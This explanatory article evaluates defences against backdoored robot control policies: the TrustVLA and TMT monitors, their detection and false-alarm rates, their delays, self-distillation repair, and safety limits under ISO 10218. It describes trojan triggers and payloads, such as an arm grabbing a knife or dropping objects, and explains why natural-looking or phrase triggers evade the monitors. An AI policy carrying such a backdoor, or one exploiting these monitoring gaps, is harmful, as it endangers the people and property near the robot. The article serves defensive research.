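On OpenVLA, TrustVLA detected 3,989 of 4,000 triggered rollouts and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean ones. Most of the remaining failures occurred because TrustVLA didn't locate the trigger region precisely. When Fu and colleagues supplied the exact location of BadVLA's trigger, average success rose from 90.2% to 96.1%. In a smaller test on the longer tasks, the failures occurred when the robot had to put a mug and a pudding near a plate, or put a book in a caddy. In such crowded scenes, a poorly placed region can cover something the robot needs to see.

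The monitor added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each clean query, in which the policy reads a new image and outputs its next commands. The policy itself took a little over 100 milliseconds per query, so an owner could leave the monitor on all day.

TrustVLA handles only visual triggers that occupy a small part of the image. Masking a region cannot remove a trigger phrase, an unusual starting pose or a colour filter over the whole picture. Screening the instructions separately may not help much. When Li and colleagues asked a language model to pick out instructions containing BackdoorVLA's trigger phrase, the attack still succeeded in 54.67% of rollouts.

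Triggers that blend into the scene are also harder to remove. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier defence called Bera, which also finds suspicious patches and redraws them. On real robots, with 30 trials per task, Bera cut attack success from 90–97% to 3–13% when the trigger was a checkerboard covering a tenth of the view. It was less effective when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which looked natural in a scene with a drinks can. An attacker who wants a trigger to appear in ordinary kitchens would have good reason to choose something like the cap.

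### TMT

The monitor in *TMT* learns what the policy's internal activity looks like when no trigger is present, then raises an alarm when the activity departs from that pattern. One part checks the features that enter the policy's main network. These form a table X of N lists, each with d numbers. A small network f learns, in effect, to output −X for familiar inputs, using the average features from the previous query, c, as context. The score is

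$$s = \frac{\lVert X + f(X, c)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

Suppose X contains two numbers, 0.6 and −0.2. If f outputs −0.5 and 0.2, the sums are 0.1 and 0, and the score is 0.01/2, or 0.005. If the features are unfamiliar and f outputs −0.1 and 0.4, the sums are 0.5 and 0.2, and the score is 0.29/2, or 0.145.

The other part predicts how the features change between two neighbouring layers and measures its largest errors. A triggered input may look ordinary when it enters the network but change unusually as it passes through. TMT raises an alarm if either part's score exceeds its threshold.

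The main tests used OpenVLA-OFT policies on LIBERO-10. The monitor was trained on three tasks and tested on rollouts of unseen tasks. The table also shows results for a monitor trained on every task, and for TrustVLA, which TMT's developers tested on the unseen tasks.

| | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks: triggered rollouts detected | 100% | 83.43% | 73.6% |
| Unseen tasks: false alarms | 0.57% | 8.57% | 0% |
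| Needless stops at 200 clean rollouts a day | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Familiar tasks: triggered rollouts detected | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Familiar tasks: false alarms | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.25% |
| TrustVLA, unseen tasks: detected | 100% | 18% | 0.4% |
| TrustVLA, unseen tasks: false alarms | 0.57% | 50.86% | 0.4% |

TrustVLA did worse than guessing on GoBA, flagging clean rollouts more often than triggered ones. Unfamiliar tasks explain only part of this, because even on familiar tasks it detected 18.6% of triggered rollouts and wrongly flagged 22.2% of clean ones. GoBA's trigger is a box, a compact physical object of the kind TrustVLA is meant to handle. TMT's developers had an interest in their own method doing better, and they had to adapt TrustVLA for the comparison. But their version was not simply broken, since it matched Fu and colleagues' good results on BadVLA.

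BadVLA is probably the easiest of the three attacks to detect, because it pushes the features of triggered images far from those of ordinary ones. GoBA and DropVLA teach the policy different actions without requiring that separation. A monitor's score on BadVLA is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect a trojan that makes the robot pick up the wrong object.

### Needless stops

At 200 rollouts a day, a false-alarm rate of 8.57% causes about 17 needless stops a day. If the trigger appears once in 10,000 rollouts, the robot will take about 50 days to encounter it. By then, the monitor will have stopped the robot needlessly about 857 times, and an operator used to dismissing false alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

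The 0% false alarm rate for DropVLA is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a test of 250 clean rollouts. If the test was that size, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about two needless stops a day.

Owners can reduce false alarms by recording trigger-free rollouts of every task the robot will do. For GoBA, this lowered the rate from 8.57% to 0.6%, or about one stop a day, but the rate for BadVLA rose from 0.57% to 1.6%. Owners don't know which kind of trojan a policy contains, if any, so they can best estimate the false-alarm rate from a few hundred ordinary rollouts at the site.

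### What the monitor needs in advance

Both monitors depend on rollouts known to be free of triggers, but an owner who does not know the trigger cannot be sure that a scene lacks it. If the trigger is a red mug that always stands on the bench, the mug will be in the recordings and the monitor will learn to treat the triggered state as normal. The owner would probably notice a robot that failed every task, but might miss a payload that only shifts each placement by a few millimetres. The safest place to record is a bench with only the objects needed for the task. Repeating some rollouts with different objects of the same kind would also help.

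TMT also needs an incident on a familiar task before it can choose which pair of layers to watch. When the input check flags a rollout, TMT looks for unusually large prediction errors between layers. If it finds them, it counts the incident as confirmed and selects the pair whose error is furthest above normal. No person has to label the rollout as malicious, so a strange but harmless rollout could lead TMT to watch the wrong layers.

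All the results on unseen tasks were measured after this step. Until a trojan has fired once on a familiar task, the owner has only the input check, which detected 0.57% of GoBA rollouts and 15.2% of DropVLA rollouts on unseen tasks. On familiar tasks, the input check detected 95.4% and 100%, so it could probably find the first incident. But the robot would carry out at least part of the payload before TMT was fully working.

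*TMT* describes its comparisons as post hoc, so its developers may have chosen some settings after seeing the test results. Independent tests on other trojans would be useful, particularly those triggered by a phrase alone or by a starting pose.

### The real-arm test

TMT's monitor was also tested on a WidowX AI arm running π0.5 with a GoBA trojan triggered by an aubergine. In one demonstration, the user told the arm to put a carrot in a pot, but with the aubergine present, the arm picked up a knife and moved it towards the centre of the work area. The monitor learned from two pick-and-place tasks and was tested on two others, with 30 rollouts per task. It detected every triggered rollout and raised no false alarms.

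The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 60 clean rollouts. Even with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.9%, or nearly ten needless stops a day. The test may also have been easy, since RND, a much simpler method that uses only the robot's own state, scored just as well on the arm. In simulation, RND had detected only 0.57% of GoBA rollouts on unseen tasks and wrongly flagged 37.43% of clean ones.

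### Whether an alarm comes before harm

*TMT* measures detection delay as the number of policy queries from when the trigger appears to the first alarm. On unseen tasks, the average delay was 0 for BadVLA, 0.28 for GoBA and 5.68 for DropVLA. These averages exclude triggered rollouts that never raised an alarm, which made up about a quarter of the triggered rollouts for DropVLA.

In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, OpenVLA-OFT outputs eight commands per query on LIBERO. If TMT's developers kept that setting, a delay of 5.68 queries would equal about 45 commands. An arm that carries out 20 commands a second would complete them in 2.3 seconds.

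For GoBA, an average of 0.28 queries is about two commands, or a tenth of a second. The arm still has to reach the box, grasp it and carry it, so there would usually be time to stop the arm after an alarm. With BadVLA, the alarm comes on the first triggered query, and the robot's software could discard that query's commands before the arm moves.

DropVLA is different because the gripper opens almost at once, as Xu and colleagues found. An object dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds. An alarm after 2.3 seconds would come too late to save it, as would one after about one second, the average delay on familiar tasks. The alarm could still stop the robot from dropping the next object.

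The owner must also decide what the robot should do when an alarm sounds. Cutting the power may let an arm without brakes sag or release its load. Holding still with the gripper closed is usually safer, but not if the arm is holding a pan over a flame.

### Removing the trojan

Common repair methods work poorly on robot policies. When Fu and colleagues reset the 20% of the network's modules that differed most from the original base, BadVLA still made the policy fail 99.9% of the tasks it could otherwise do, and INFUSE made it fail 60.1%. They also tried pruning, which removes units that look suspicious, but in one complete test the pruned policy failed all 500 attempts even without a trigger.

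*TMT* presents a more successful method called self-distillation. It keeps a frozen copy of the trojaned policy as a teacher and trains a second copy, the student. Two simulated scenes run side by side, identical except that one contains the trigger. The teacher sees only the ordinary scene, and its commands move the arm in both. The student learns to give the teacher's command for either image by minimising

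$$\lVert \pi_{\text{new}}(o) - \pi_{\text{old}}(o)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_{\text{new}}(\tilde{o}) - \pi_{\text{old}}(o)\rVert^2$$

where o is the ordinary observation and õ is the one with the trigger. The first term preserves the policy's normal behaviour, and the second teaches it to ignore the trigger. On LIBERO-10, this restored nearly all of the lost performance:

| Attack | Clean success before | Clean success after | Triggered success before | Triggered success after |
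|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 91.8% | 0% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.5% |

This training method needs examples that contain the trigger, and finding them is the hardest part of the investigation. A recording of an alarm may help, since it shows what was in front of the camera. The owner would also have to recreate each scene with and without the trigger, which is easy in a simulator but slow with a physical robot. If the policy has a second trojan with a different trigger, this training would not specifically target it.

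For most owners, it is better to discard the download and fine-tune the original base on their own demonstrations. That removes everything the uploader added, even if nobody has found the trojan or its trigger. With LoRA, fine-tuning OpenVLA takes less than a day on one data-centre processor. Training must start from the original developer's release, because the INFUSE trojan that Zhou and colleagues planted in a base model survived clean fine-tuning.

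Self-distillation makes more sense when the owner can't reproduce what the download does, for example because the uploader trained it on thousands of private demonstrations. Even then, the repaired policy should go through the same tests as any other unfamiliar download.

### Limits that do not depend on the weights

A robot's controller can limit the arm's speed and the area it moves in, whatever the policy commands. These limits work even against undetected trojans, provided that the policy's software cannot change them.

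The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. According to iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, Part 1 covers the robot itself, including emergency stops, mechanical and software limits on motion, and limits on power and force. ANSI, the US standards body, notes that the new edition also specifies how to measure the maximum force of one class of robot. Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the objects and the surrounding space. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, sets requirements for monitoring speed and keeping a safe distance between the robot and people.

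Part 2 now also includes the rules for robots that work close to people, which used to be in a separate document. According to the safety consultancy IBF Solutions, the rules distinguish between contact that clamps part of the body and contact that only pushes it away. They limit force, which matters most for broad contact with the arm, and pressure, which matters most for sharp edges on a tool or object.

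Industrial standards do not cover every robot that might run a downloaded policy. Part 2 excludes household products and service robots that the public can approach, so someone with a cheap arm in a kitchen has to choose the limits without its guidance. Part 2 covers intended use and misuse that the installer can reasonably foresee, so an installer who plans to use a stranger's policy should assume that it may send any command the controller will accept. Both parts now have cybersecurity requirements, but keeping intruders off the network does not help when the owner has installed the trojan with the policy.

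Speed limits also make a monitor more useful, because a slower arm moves less during the monitor's delay. At 0.25 metres per second, an arm can travel just under 60 centimetres in 2.3 seconds. At one metre per second, it could travel more than two metres if it had room.

The physical limits restrict some payloads much more than others:

| Payload | What the limits restrict | What remains possible |
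|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled movement | Speed, force of contact and area reached | Failed tasks and damage inside the permitted area |
| Moving the wrong object | Speed and force while carrying it | A wrong but gentle placement |
| Opening the gripper | Where and how high the arm can carry the object | The drop itself |
| Freezing | Nothing, as the arm is already still | Unfinished work, or an object held in a dangerous place |
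| Gradual drift | Movement past the boundary | Errors of a few centimetres inside it |

An object that falls one metre hits the floor at about 4.4 metres per second, however slowly the arm was moving. The harm depends mostly on what the object is. Part 2 makes a similar point about risk with the examples of a small, hot metal bolt and a large box of paper tissues. An owner can add a controller rule that lets the gripper open only over a tray or close to the table. The rule would block most of DropVLA's effect even if the trojan went undetected.

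Software filters can also check the policy's commands for likely collisions and adjust them. The method in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) avoided collisions in 82.81% of tests on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO for testing safety, so it cannot replace a hard limit. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports up to 43% fewer collisions than earlier filters. But that filter uses the policy's own attention to distinguish the target from obstacles, so if a trojan has made a different object the target, the filter may treat that object as the target too.

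The hardest payload to restrict is one that makes the arm gently put an object in the wrong place, because every movement may be slow, soft and inside the permitted area. A controller that checks only speed, force and position would not stop an arm from putting a bottle of cleaning fluid among the drinks. The owner can limit the damage by controlling what the arm can reach. In the carrot demonstration, if the knife had been in a drawer, the arm could not have picked it up.
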